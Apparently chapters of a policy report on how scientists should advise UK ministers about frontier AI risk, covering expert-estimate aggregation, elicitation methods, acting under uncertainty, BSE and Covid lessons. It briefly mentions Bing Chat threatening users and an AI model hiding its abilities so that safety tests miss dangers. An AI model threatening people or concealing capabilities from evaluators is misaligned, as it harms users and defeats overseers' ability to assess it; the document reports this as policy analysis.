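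3. **The geometric mean of the odds.** Turn each probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), which gives about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1. Multiply them together to get 0.000000133, and take the fifth root, 0.042. Turn this back into a probability: 0.042 ÷ 1.042 = 4.0%.

The choice of method could easily decide the policy. If the attack would do £100 billion of damage, and a £10 billion programme would certainly prevent it, the mean gives an expected damage of £15.2 billion, so the programme looks worth its cost. The median gives £5 billion and the third method £4 billion, so the programme looks too expensive.

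Each of these methods relies on an assumption about the advisers, so none is neutral. The mean is right if one of the five is correct and the minister has no idea which. It gives high estimates a lot of influence, and the adviser who said 50% accounts for 10 of the 15.2 percentage points. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five are looking at the same evidence and making errors in both directions. It gives more influence to very low estimates. If the most sceptical adviser changed 0.1% to 0.01%, the mean would still be 15.2%, but the geometric mean would fall to 2.6%. If she said zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the others said. The median ignores how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, so if the two most worried advisers both went up to 90%, the median would still be 5%.

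The mean also depends on whether the advisers average their estimates before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose a test result doubles everybody's odds. The advisers get 22.3% if they revise their estimates and then take the mean, but 26.4% if they take the mean first and then revise it. The geometric mean gives the same answer in either order, but it has a different fault. If the advisers separately estimate the chances of a cyber-attack, a biological attack and no attack, the combined figures for the two kinds of attack may not add up to the combined figure for an attack of either kind. Christian Genest proved in 1984 that, under fairly mild conditions, the only method free of both faults is to use one adviser's estimates and ignore the rest.

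Combining forecasts is still worthwhile when people can check the results. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. But an adviser should show the minister all five estimates next to any average, because estimates of 4%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 6% would also have a median of 5%, and a minister who received those could be much more confident.

### Better ways to ask

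Formal methods of expert elicitation are meant to improve the estimates before anyone combines them. The best known is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Saeri and colleagues used it in three rounds. In September 2025 the experts gave their ratings and reasons. In October they saw charts of everyone's answers, with the reasons but without names, and could change their own answers. They repeated this step in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

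Anonymity stops people from deferring to the most famous participant, and exchanging reasons clears up misunderstandings. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups beat a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies and lost in two. But Delphi cannot remove a real disagreement, and the MIT panel still differed sharply over catastrophes after three rounds. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute had people worried about AI spend weeks debating with sceptics. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group changed its estimate much.

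Delphi is also slow for a subject like AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a faster version in which generative AI helps experts reach a consensus. Advisers should be careful with it, because if the AI's answers tend towards 10%, as those of the models in Kauk's experiment did, the experts' answers may too.

The IDEA protocol adds a conversation. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

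1. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest, a highest and a best estimate, and says how likely the truth is to lie between the first two.
2. The experts see one another's estimates and discuss why they differ, while a facilitator makes sure that they all understand the question in the same way.
3. Each privately gives a second estimate.
4. The facilitator combines the second estimates, usually as a simple average.

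In a 2018 study, Victoria Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people to predict 14 things about the Great Barrier Reef that scientists could check later. The groups' combined answers were almost always more accurate than individuals' answers, and discussion improved both. Discussion would probably also help with AI, where "loss of control" can mean anything from an agent deleting files to the end of human government.

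Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organisers know, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a range that she is 90% sure contains the answer. If nine out of ten answers fall inside her ranges, she is well calibrated, and she gets extra credit if the ranges are narrow. A famous professor whose ranges contain only four out of ten answers may get no weight. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke checked 33 studies by setting some test questions aside, and found that the weighted answers did better than a simple average in 26 of them. An earlier check by Robert Clemen had found a much less clear advantage.

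Cooke's method works best when the test questions resemble the question advisers need answered. Volcanologists have used it on Montserrat, where they could draw on many other eruptions. There is no similar set of past AI catastrophes to ask about. Advisers could instead use questions about next year's test scores or cyber-attacks, but the 2022 tournament gives little reason to think this would work. Participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so giving more weight to the more accurate participants would not have favoured either side.

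Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from thousands of earlier crashes, and astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids using physics and past impacts. There are no comparable past events and no accepted theory for estimating the risk of extinction by AI. Harford (2026) adds in *The problem with P(doom)* that nobody will ever be able to score such a forecast properly.

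A figure like 10% does look more scientific than it is. But leaving out the number does not remove the judgement, since the health department still made one when it chose among GO-Science's scenarios. If advisers give a rough range and their reasons, critics can challenge both. It is best to treat the range as a summary of opinion and not to use it in calculations that need an exact probability.

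### One agreed statement or several views?

A single agreed statement is quick to read and easy for a minister to act on. It also has more authority. If scientists present five opinions, a company that wants to avoid regulation can point to the mildest and say the science is unsettled. In an emergency, a shared statement helps departments act together.

Stirling prefers plural and conditional advice, which sets out each reasonable interpretation of the evidence and states the assumptions and values behind it. He thinks committees waste hours negotiating a single wording when they could be writing down why their members differ. He cites the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, as a better model because it publishes its members' differing recommendations and their reasons. Its example shows that open disagreement need not destroy an institution's authority.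 But the committee also votes and announces one interest rate, so the public still gets a clear answer.

In 1999 he and a colleague studied leading science advisers' views on genetically modified crops, and mapped how their rankings of the options changed with their assumptions. Civil servants told him that this would be "absolutely no use" in making policy. But when he showed the results to Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister concerned, she liked having the alternatives laid out. This is his own account of one minister's reaction, but it suggests that officials may underestimate how much complexity their ministers can handle.

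Ministers who are told about disagreement may choose whichever expert they like, but Stirling argues that a single statement is easier to manipulate, because the pressure happens out of sight, while the experts are agreeing on the wording. The STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* argues that simple probabilities depend on assumptions most readers never see, so interested parties can pick the assumptions that produce the number they want. If advisers report each view with its assumptions, a minister who picks the most reassuring expert has to defend that expert's assumptions too.

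This reply is convincing only if the advice is public. A minister who receives five views in private can follow the most convenient one and later say, truthfully, that she took expert advice. Plural advice can also make a small minority look like half the profession, so advisers should say roughly how many experts hold each view and how strong their evidence is. Giving such advice can be unpleasant for the scientists, too. Stirling sat on the panel for the government's 2003 review of genetically modified crops, which reported its members' differences openly, and the panel's minutes recorded covert attempts to damage his career.

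For frontier AI, the case for plural advice is fairly strong because the disagreements often concern different things. Yann LeCun and the signatories of the scientists' letter both complained about badly built test environments. A statement that all of them could sign would have covered only that point, and saying that "experts are divided" would have hidden it.

### The same finding in three forms

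An adviser could report the longitudinal panel's forecasts on catastrophe in any of these ways. As one agreed statement, they might read:

> Experts think it very unlikely that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. They put the chance at about 2%.

With likelihood separated from confidence:

> The typical expert estimate is about 2% by 2050. We have low confidence in this figure because nothing like this event has happened before, experts differ widely, and similar forecasters have underestimated AI progress.

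And as plural, conditional advice:

> The typical expert puts the chance by 2050 at about 1% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and about 5% if it already matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work. Experts also disagree about whether smaller disasters would make governments act in time, and those who think so give lower estimates. Some researchers outside the panel give much higher estimates, and others say that no estimate is possible.

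The first version takes five seconds to read and would fit in a speech, but the minister might reasonably conclude from it that the matter is settled and minor. She would learn from the second not to rely on the number. She would learn what the number depends on only from the third, and could then ask AISI how fast AI is improving and her own officials what they would do after a smaller disaster. But the third is about three times as long as the first, and a busy minister may not finish it. A good briefing could put the second version at the top of the page and the third underneath.

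## How much evidence should a government have before it acts?

A government needs very little evidence to justify making AI companies share what they know, and more to justify restricting what they build. For most precautions, the amount depends on how bad the harm would be, the precaution's downsides, and how much damage could happen while scientists look for better evidence. A government should often act well before it thinks the harm is likely.

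### The evidence dilemma

The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. The International AI Safety Report used the term in its first full edition, which the UK government published in January 2025, and warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. But if AI suddenly improved, a government that had waited could be unprepared, or unable to reduce the risk at all. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) added in a later edition that ineffective early measures can become entrenched.

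The International AI Safety Report 2025 was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI released early results for a model called o3, which beat every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Yoshua Bengio added a note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test he had thought out of reach until recently, and that there was no evidence yet about its effects in the real world. A minister reading the note would have learned that AI had just improved a great deal, but would not have known how to respond.

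The problem is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that a new technology is easiest to change when nobody knows what needs changing. By the time people find out, they depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

### Is the evidence neutral?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments should not require strong evidence before introducing any AI regulation. They support using evidence, but think the existing evidence is biased towards inaction.

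Governments may lack evidence of harm partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft dealt with the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also hard to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but it may still describe them in subtly worse terms. And a good safety record can be misleading if disasters are rare. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986.

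Tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited scientific uncertainty to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues fear that AI companies will do the same. They print part of a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco next to a 2024 letter from members of Congress about a Californian AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. The passages sound alike, but this is limited evidence of stalling, because people who ask for more evidence use much the same words whether they are stalling or are right to ask.

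Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 19 co-authors argued for evidence-based AI policy in the journal *Science* in July 2025. They acknowledged, citing tobacco and fossil fuels, that companies can abuse demands for evidence. They want officials to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. AISI's virology experiment measured something similar by comparing people who had a frontier model with people who had only the internet.

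The two groups disagree mainly about how much evidence a government needs before it adopts strict rules. In a 2024 essay that Casper and colleagues quote, Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper's group replied that the essay's proposals were too vague to act on and that the essay did not disclose five authors' ties to companies. The *Science* article does list such ties, including Fei-Fei Li's position at World Labs, an AI company.

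Marginal risk is a sensible test for a model that people can already use. It is much harder to apply to next year's model because, as Casper's group points out, forecasts of marginal risk are always partly speculative. A government that insisted on measuring marginal risk before acting would always be regulating the previous generation of AI.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper's group distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a rule that every packet must list its nutritional content is process regulation. If scientists know little about a risk, that can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a good reason to introduce process rules quickly, because those rules will help scientists learn more.

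Bommasani's group reaches much the same conclusion, and the two papers agree on several measures:

- Developers and outsiders should test models before release.
- Companies should have to tell governments and the public more about how they manage safety.
- Someone should monitor what models do after release, and collect reports of incidents.

Bommasani's group notes that governments still have to decide who must report incidents, what counts as an incident and who needs to be told. They suggest learning from a 2022 American law on reporting cyber-attacks. They also want legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, whereas Casper's group asks only that companies disclose whether they offer such protection.

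Casper's group listed 15 rules and institutions that would produce evidence, and checked which ones seven governments had in place in February 2025. The EU had nine in full and five in part. Britain had one, AISI, and does not appear to have legislated for any of the others since.

Companies may object that such rules are a burden. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require. This answer is weaker for small developers, but a government can exempt them by applying the rules only to models that cost a lot to train. Companies may also object that the rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer convincingly that if the information persuades politicians to go further, then evidence-based policy is working.

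A more serious worry is that companies will file documents that nobody reads. Casper's group wants courts to be able to compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, so that careless ones stand out. The group also argues that voluntary disclosure is unlikely to be enough. Lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since an opponent could use an engineer's email in court. Unless the law requires companies to record such concerns, there may be nothing to disclose.

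The case for compulsory incident reporting now seems strong enough for Britain to act without further evidence. Both groups of academics support reporting, more than 400 scientists asked for it in their October letter, and OpenAI told MPs it should be binding.

### Act now or wait a year?

Restricting a model costs more than collecting information about it, so a government has to compare that cost with the harm it might prevent. Suppose that a harm would cost £100 billion if it happened, and that a precaution costs £3 billion and would halve the harm. These figures are invented. If *p* is the probability that the harm is coming, the expected costs in billions are:

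1. **Do nothing:** 100*p*.
2. **Act now:** 3 + 50*p*, which is the price of the precaution plus the half of the harm that it does not prevent.

Acting has a lower expected loss than doing nothing when 3 + 50*p* is less than 100*p*, so the government should act when *p*, the probability of harm, is more than 3 ÷ 50, or 6%. A minister who waited until the harm was more likely than not would therefore wait far too long. At a probability of 15%, the expected loss is 15 from doing nothing and 3 + 7.5 = 10.5 from acting.

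Suppose the government could instead wait a year for a study that will settle whether the harm is coming, and pay for the precaution only if it is. The risk is that some of the damage will happen during that year, with no precaution to reduce it.

If a fifth of the damage would fall in that year, a harm that occurs costs 20 during the year, 3 for the precaution and 40 afterwards (half of the remaining 80), a total of 63. The chance of this is 15%, and otherwise the government pays nothing, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.15 × 63 = 9.45, which is less than the cost of acting now. If four fifths of the damage would fall in that year, the total is 80 + 3 + 10 = 93, and the expected cost of waiting is 0.15 × 93 = 13.95, which is well above the cost of acting now.

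Waiting saves £3 billion in the 85% of cases where the harm is not coming, an average saving of £2.55 billion. But it also gives up the chance to halve the first year's damage, which costs an average of £1.5 billion in the first case (0.15 × £10 billion) and £6 billion in the second (0.15 × £40 billion). At a 15% probability of harm, the average saving equals the average loss when 34% of the damage would fall in the first year.

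The government often has a better choice than either. Suppose it can pay for the precaution at £1 billion a year for three years, and cancel it if the study finds no danger. The total cost is 3 + 50 = £53 billion if the harm is coming and £1 billion if it is not. The expected cost is therefore 0.15 × 53 + 0.85 × 1 = £8.8 billion, no matter how early the damage would occur.

| Choice, at a probability of 15% | Expected cost (£ billion) |
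|---|---|
| Do nothing | 15 |
| Wait, if four fifths of the damage falls in the first year | 13.95 |
| Act now and pay in full | 10.5 |
| Wait, if a fifth of the damage falls in the first year | 9.45 |
| Act now, study the danger and cancel if there is none | 8.8 |

This is an argument for rules that expire unless Parliament renews them, which would also help prevent bad rules from becoming entrenched. The argument fails if the precaution is hard to undo, for example because a company has moved its researchers abroad in response.

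The calculation leaves out several things:

- **The study may be wrong.** If it missed a real danger one time in four, waiting in the cheaper case would cost about 10.8 instead of 9.45, which is more than acting now. That still ignores false alarms and the price of the study.
- **Nobody knows the probability.** The five invented estimates in the previous chapter's example averaged 15% by one method and 4% by another, and the 6% threshold lies between them.
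- **A late precaution may not work as well.** Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, no government can recall the copies.
- **Some harms have no price.** A country can recover from losing £100 billion, but nobody recovers from extinction.

Scientists may help a minister most by saying how soon the damage would start. Tests of hacking ability go out of date within months, and downloadable models soon catch up with the best closed ones, so a year is a long time to wait for a study of AI-enabled cyber-attacks. Waiting a year might be reasonable for a study of how AI affects children's education.

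### Mad cow disease

British ministers faced the evidence dilemma in the 1980s with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which destroys the brains of cattle. Government vets identified it in 1986. According to an MP's account of the official inquiry (Hansard, 2001), ministers knew by 24 February 1988 that some civil servants were worried BSE might affect human health, but they did not tell the public.

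That year the government asked for advice from a small group of scientists led by Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. They reasoned largely by analogy with scrapie, a similar disease that had existed in sheep for some two centuries without apparent harm to people. In February 1989 they reported that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health, but that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong.

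Ministers and officials repeated the first statement for years and tended to forget the second. In May 1990 news broke that a domestic cat had died of a similar disease. This should have weakened the comparison with scrapie, which cats were not known to catch. The chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, still said that everyone could eat British beef safely, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

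Officials often said there was no evidence that BSE could infect people. This was true but hardly reassuring, because the human disease probably takes about a decade or longer to appear. Even if people had already caught it from beef, nobody would have expected to see many cases by 1990.

A lack of evidence is reassuring only if a search would probably have found the danger. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and a test finds nothing. If the test detects 90% of real dangers, the chance falls to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.8), or about 2%. If it detects only 10% of them, the chance is still 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.8), or about 18%. When an AI model hides its abilities, a test that would otherwise detect most dangers can miss most of them.

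On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form, variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, has killed 178 people in Britain.

Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led the inquiry, which reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not deliberately lied but that its "campaign of reassurance" was a mistake. Ministers and officials had wanted to prevent panic and protect beef exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*. Phillips wanted governments to be open about uncertainty and to trust the public to respond sensibly.

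The British government took precautions against BSE before it had proof. In 1988 it banned the cattle feed that was spreading the disease, and in November 1989 it banned the riskiest parts of cattle, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food. The Phillips inquiry thought these measures were sensible but sometimes late and badly enforced. Ministers' repeated assurances that beef was safe made this worse, because they gave slaughterhouse workers little reason to be careful about removing every piece of spinal cord. A government that tells AI companies to take precautions while telling everyone else not to worry could easily have the same problem.

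In their November 2026 letter to Andy Burnham, AISI's directors treated a lack of evidence that safety techniques would keep working as a reason for concern. Officials in 1990 had taken the opposite approach, treating a lack of evidence of danger as a reason for calm.

### Precautions have risks too

People who favour early action often cite BSE because the danger turned out to be real. In other cases it did not. In February 1976 a soldier in New Jersey died of swine flu, and the American government, fearing a pandemic, vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine caused Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can lead to paralysis, in about one in every 100,000 people who received it.

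Under the precautionary principle, governments should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. In its weak form, which governments adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". In stronger forms, governments must act against any possible serious harm, or people who want to do something new must first show that it is safe.

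Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. Banning nuclear power avoids nuclear accidents but may lead to more deaths from coal smoke, so a principle that forbids nuclear power should also forbid the ban. He thinks people miss this because they focus on the risks that come to mind most easily. Delaying the release of an AI model that is good at finding weaknesses in software would keep it from criminals, but also from hospitals that could use it to repair their systems.

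The earlier calculation can include this objection. Suppose the £3 billion precaution also had a 5% chance of causing a different £100 billion harm. The expected cost of acting now would then be £10.5 billion + £5 billion = £15.5 billion, slightly more than the £15 billion for doing nothing.

Defenders of the principle have replied in at least three ways. The philosopher Daniel Steel accepts that precautions carry risks, but argues that those risks must be judged by the same standard as the danger the precaution addresses. If there is good reason to think that AI might cause a catastrophe and much less reason to think that a short delay would, the principle supports the delay. It fails to give an answer only when the two threats are equally serious and the evidence for them is equally strong.

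Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, would limit the precautionary principle to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people would lose little that they care about by taking precautions. Loss of control over AI arguably meets the first two conditions. Optimists and pessimists disagree about the third, because someone who expects AI to cure cancer within a few years would see a great loss in waiting.

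Nassim Taleb and colleagues would reserve the precautionary principle for risks of ruin, from which there is no recovery. Even small risks of ruin add up if people keep taking them. A 1% chance each year becomes a 63% chance over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). According to Casper and colleagues, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using the principle for AI because they do not think governments should act on speculative estimates of future risk. Taleb's calculation does depend on the annual risk. If that were one in a million instead of 1%, the risk over a century would be only about 0.01%.

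Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle and supports extra caution about catastrophes, so he and his critics disagree less than it first appears. The principle is a good answer to an official who refuses to act without proof. It is much less helpful for choosing between two expensive precautions, because a minister still has to compare their costs and side effects.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

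People who disagree about whether a danger is coming may still agree on what to do if it arrives. They can set a threshold in advance, so that a particular test result triggers a particular action. For example, if a model helps novices plan a biological attack much better than the internet does, a company could promise not to release it until its safeguards have withstood a month of attempts by outside experts to break them. Bommasani's group recommends such "if-then" rules and points out that governments already use them in fiscal, climate and disaster policy.

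The UK government's 2025 edition of the safety report describes two approaches to deciding when to act. One requires a precaution when new evidence of danger appears, and the other requires a developer to provide evidence of safety before it releases a model. An inconclusive test would therefore block a release only under the second approach.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents explaining how they would manage such risks, according to Bengio and colleagues.

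Some of these commitments have had an effect. The companies that added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 did so after inconclusive tests, acting without proof of danger, as the second version requires. But extra safeguards are fairly cheap compared with holding back a product. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is better evidence that the commitments have an effect, although it has not said publicly that a threshold set in advance required it to.

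*If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion article in The Business Times, said that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds and then moved them as competition increased. Changing a threshold can be right, since early tests were often crude, but it is suspicious when a company does so just as its next model approaches the limit.

Companies have also said openly that their safety commitments depend on what competitors do. OpenAI said in its April 2025 policy that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards were inadequate, arguing that stopping alone would not help if others carried on. This argument is reasonable for any one company, but if every company accepts it, none of the thresholds will hold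 when they matter most.

Governments also break their own rules under pressure. EU countries had agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income or face a procedure that could end in fines. When France and Germany broke the limit, finance ministers suspended the procedure against them in November 2003, even though the rule had been in a treaty for a decade. Even a legal threshold can fail if the people who enforce it are the ones it would hurt.

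A threshold is more likely to hold if someone other than the developer runs the test, and if anyone who waives the action has to publish the reasons. The test should also be hard to fool. Some laws rely on the computing power used to train a model, which the model's behaviour cannot disguise. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Computing power would be a bad basis for banning a model. Casper and colleagues admit that it is a poor guide to danger, but think it is good enough to decide who has to file paperwork.

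Britain already has suitable tests, such as AISI's Zero Energy network, but there appears to be no public record that the government agreed beforehand what it would do if a model broke into it. The National Cyber Security Centre gave its advice on faster repairs only after two models had broken in. If ministers had agreed on that response in the summer, hospitals could have spent the autumn hiring staff to carry it out.

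## Where does scientific advice end and political judgement begin?

Scientific advice ends where someone has to decide how much risk to accept, who should bear it and what to give up in return. The boundary is blurred because scientists choose what to count and how strong the evidence must be before they warn anyone. British governments handled it badly over drugs in 2009 and Covid-19 in 2020. They did better in November 2026, when AISI's directors included their doubts in their warning to Andy Burnham about AI, and he read those doubts aloud to MPs. The decisions he announced that day were still political, and testing could not have settled them.

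### Four roles for a scientist

The American political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles for scientists in *The Honest Broker* (2007). Suppose a new model is good at breaking into computer networks, and a minister wonders whether to ask its developer to delay the release. This is realistic, since Anthropic was delaying its next model for safety checks when Burnham spoke to MPs, according to *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI. Sytuacja jest alarmująca* in Polish Express.

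| Role | What the scientist does | Should the developer delay the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes research and leaves others to use it | Publishes a paper on how the model finds weaknesses in software |
| Science arbiter | Answers the factual questions that a decision-maker asks | Tells the minister that the model broke into the test network in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Issue advocate | Argues for one choice | Tells her to ask for a three-month delay |
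| Honest broker of policy options | Sets out the choices and what each would probably lead to | Compares releasing the model now, giving it to hospitals and banks first, waiting three months, and never releasing it |

Pielke thinks all four roles are legitimate and that the best one depends on the question. If a tornado is heading for a building, everyone inside wants to survive, so a scientist who knows its path can more or less settle what they should do. Facts settle much less in an argument about abortion, because the two sides want different things. Where values conflict or the science is very uncertain, Pielke sees more need for advocates and honest brokers. The decision to delay an AI model is somewhere in between. Nobody wants criminals to shut down a hospital, but people disagree about how much useful software or profit to give up to reduce that risk.

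He warns most strongly against stealth advocacy, in which scientists argue for a policy while claiming to talk only about science. An adviser who wants a delay might tell the minister that "the science shows the model isn't safe to release". Testers can measure how often the model breaks into a network, but whether it is safe enough to release also depends on how much risk the country is willing to accept. The adviser has made that judgement for the minister without telling her.

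Honest brokerage is difficult for one person. Someone who tests models may know little about how a delay would affect hospitals or competition, so Pielke would usually give the job to a committee with varied expertise. Even a committee has to leave some options out. GO-Science's 2023 paper on frontier AI mainly described the range of expert opinion about the risks. Dame Angela McLean called it "honest brokerage", but by Pielke's definition it was closer to arbitration, because an honest broker would also have compared the ways ministers could respond to those risks.

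### Can scientists leave values out?

Science arbiters are supposed to answer factual questions without considering what is at stake. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they can't. His argument concerns what philosophers now call inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one might be wrong.
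3. She therefore has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is a value judgement.
6. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

In Rudner's example, people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

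Suppose that wrongly calling a model harmless would do 99 times as much damage as wrongly calling it dangerous. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected damage is 99*p* from calling it harmless and 1 − *p* from calling it dangerous, so an adviser should call it harmless only if *p* is below 1%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. Two advisers who agreed on every fact, including that the probability was 10%, could therefore give a minister opposite answers if they weighed the two mistakes differently.

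Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide how to act on it. A scientist who tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus may not know whether doctors will give it to children or vets will give it to animals, and the two uses call for different standards of proof. AI testers are often in this position, because a bank may use a test result to decide how quickly to repair its software, while a minister may use the same result to decide whether to oppose a model's release.

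Rudner had foreseen this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% still accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 10%. Jeffrey has the stronger argument, because a forecaster can give a 30% chance of rain without deciding who should carry an umbrella.

Heather Douglas gave a stronger answer in a 2000 paper and in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). She argued that scientists make judgements long before they have a probability to report. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and the pathologists had to decide whether to count them as tumours. Counting them protects the public but risks imposing needless rules on industry.

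AI testers have borderline cases too. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 10 of 100 attempts, and in another 15 it gets in only because of a fault in the test. A tester could report 10% or 25%. AISI faced a similar choice with its Zero Energy test, where a set-up error let the models reach internal systems too easily. It counted the runs as successes and disclosed the error so readers could judge for themselves.

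Douglas thinks that values can help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but that wanting a claim to be true is never a reason to accept it. A tester who fears a cyber-attack may count the 15 doubtful runs as long as she says so, but she may not invent results.

Gregor Betz defended Jeffrey's side in 2013 by arguing that scientists can hedge. The tester could report "between 10% and 25%" and avoid choosing. This works well for a test with a few doubtful runs, but badly for a question like whether people will lose control of AI, where a range wide enough to satisfy every expert would run from almost 0 to almost 100%. An adviser who narrows that range to something a minister can use has to judge which error matters more.

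Much of Jeffrey's position still applies to an adviser on AI. She should give a minister a probability or a range instead of the word "safe" whenever she has the evidence for one. But she should also report the choices behind the number, as Douglas would want. Before a test, she could also ask ministers how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one real danger. She can't ask them about every borderline run, only about the few that would change the conclusion.

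### The dismissal of David Nutt

David Nutt, a professor of psychopharmacology, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises ministers on how harmful drugs are and which legal class they belong in. The class determines the maximum penalties. The council recommended keeping cannabis in class C, the lowest, and moving ecstasy down from A to B. Ministers rejected both and moved cannabis up to B.

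Nutt criticised the government's approach in a lecture published in October 2009, and ranked alcohol as the fifth most harmful of 20 drugs, tobacco ninth, cannabis 11th and ecstasy 18th. Alan Johnson, the home secretary, made him resign on 30 October, arguing that he could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks.

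Johnson was right that ministers do not have to base a drug's classification only on its harm. They may also consider how teenagers would interpret a lower classification, or whether the police could enforce it. But Johnson could have rejected Nutt's advice, and explained why, without dismissing him. Nutt was openly arguing for a change of policy, which Pielke would call legitimate advocacy. However, such advocacy is harder to combine with chairing a committee that ministers expect to be neutral.

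Nutt's ranking also contained value judgements. It drew on a method in which experts scored each drug for nine kinds of harm, including physical damage, dependence and effects on society, and averaged the scores, which treated all nine as equally important. Someone who cared mainly about deaths, or mainly about families, could reasonably have used the same scores to rank the drugs differently.

The government's *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*, published in March 2010, allows independent advisers to speak publicly about their advice, even when it conflicts with policy, as long as they respect confidentiality. It also says that ministers should explain any decision to reject advice. An earlier draft had asked advisers and ministers to work towards a "shared position", but the government dropped this after scientists objected.

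The principles protect members of independent committees, but not scientists employed by the government, such as McLean and AISI's staff, who follow civil service rules. Civil servants must give ministers honest advice but cannot publish it without permission. The government has therefore put much of its expertise on frontier AI into an institute whose scientists have less freedom to speak than Nutt's successors on the drugs council.

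### "Following the science"

In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers repeatedly said that they were "following the science". Sir Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the Covid-19 Inquiry that he was at first glad the government was taking science seriously, but soon came to see the phrase as "a millstone round our necks" because it confused technical advice with political decisions.

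Baroness Hallett, the former judge who chairs the inquiry, published its report on political decision-making in November 2025. She found that SAGE had given high-quality advice at extreme speed, but that the government had made this advice less useful by not setting clear objectives. A scientist who can estimate how many deaths a lockdown would prevent still cannot say whether to impose one without knowing whether ministers most want to prevent deaths, keep hospitals from being overwhelmed or keep schools open. Hallett recommended recruiting SAGE's experts more openly. She also criticised the phrase "following the science" for obscuring the fact that ministers, not their advisers, make the decisions.

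Ministers did not always follow SAGE's advice. On 21 September 2020 its members listed a short lockdown, or "circuit breaker", among the measures the government should consider immediately. Boris Johnson chose milder restrictions, and England's second lockdown did not begin until 5 November. He was entitled to give more weight to jobs and schools than SAGE had, since it did not advise on the economy. But voters who had heard that the government was following the science could not have known he was making this choice until SAGE's minutes came out on 12 October.

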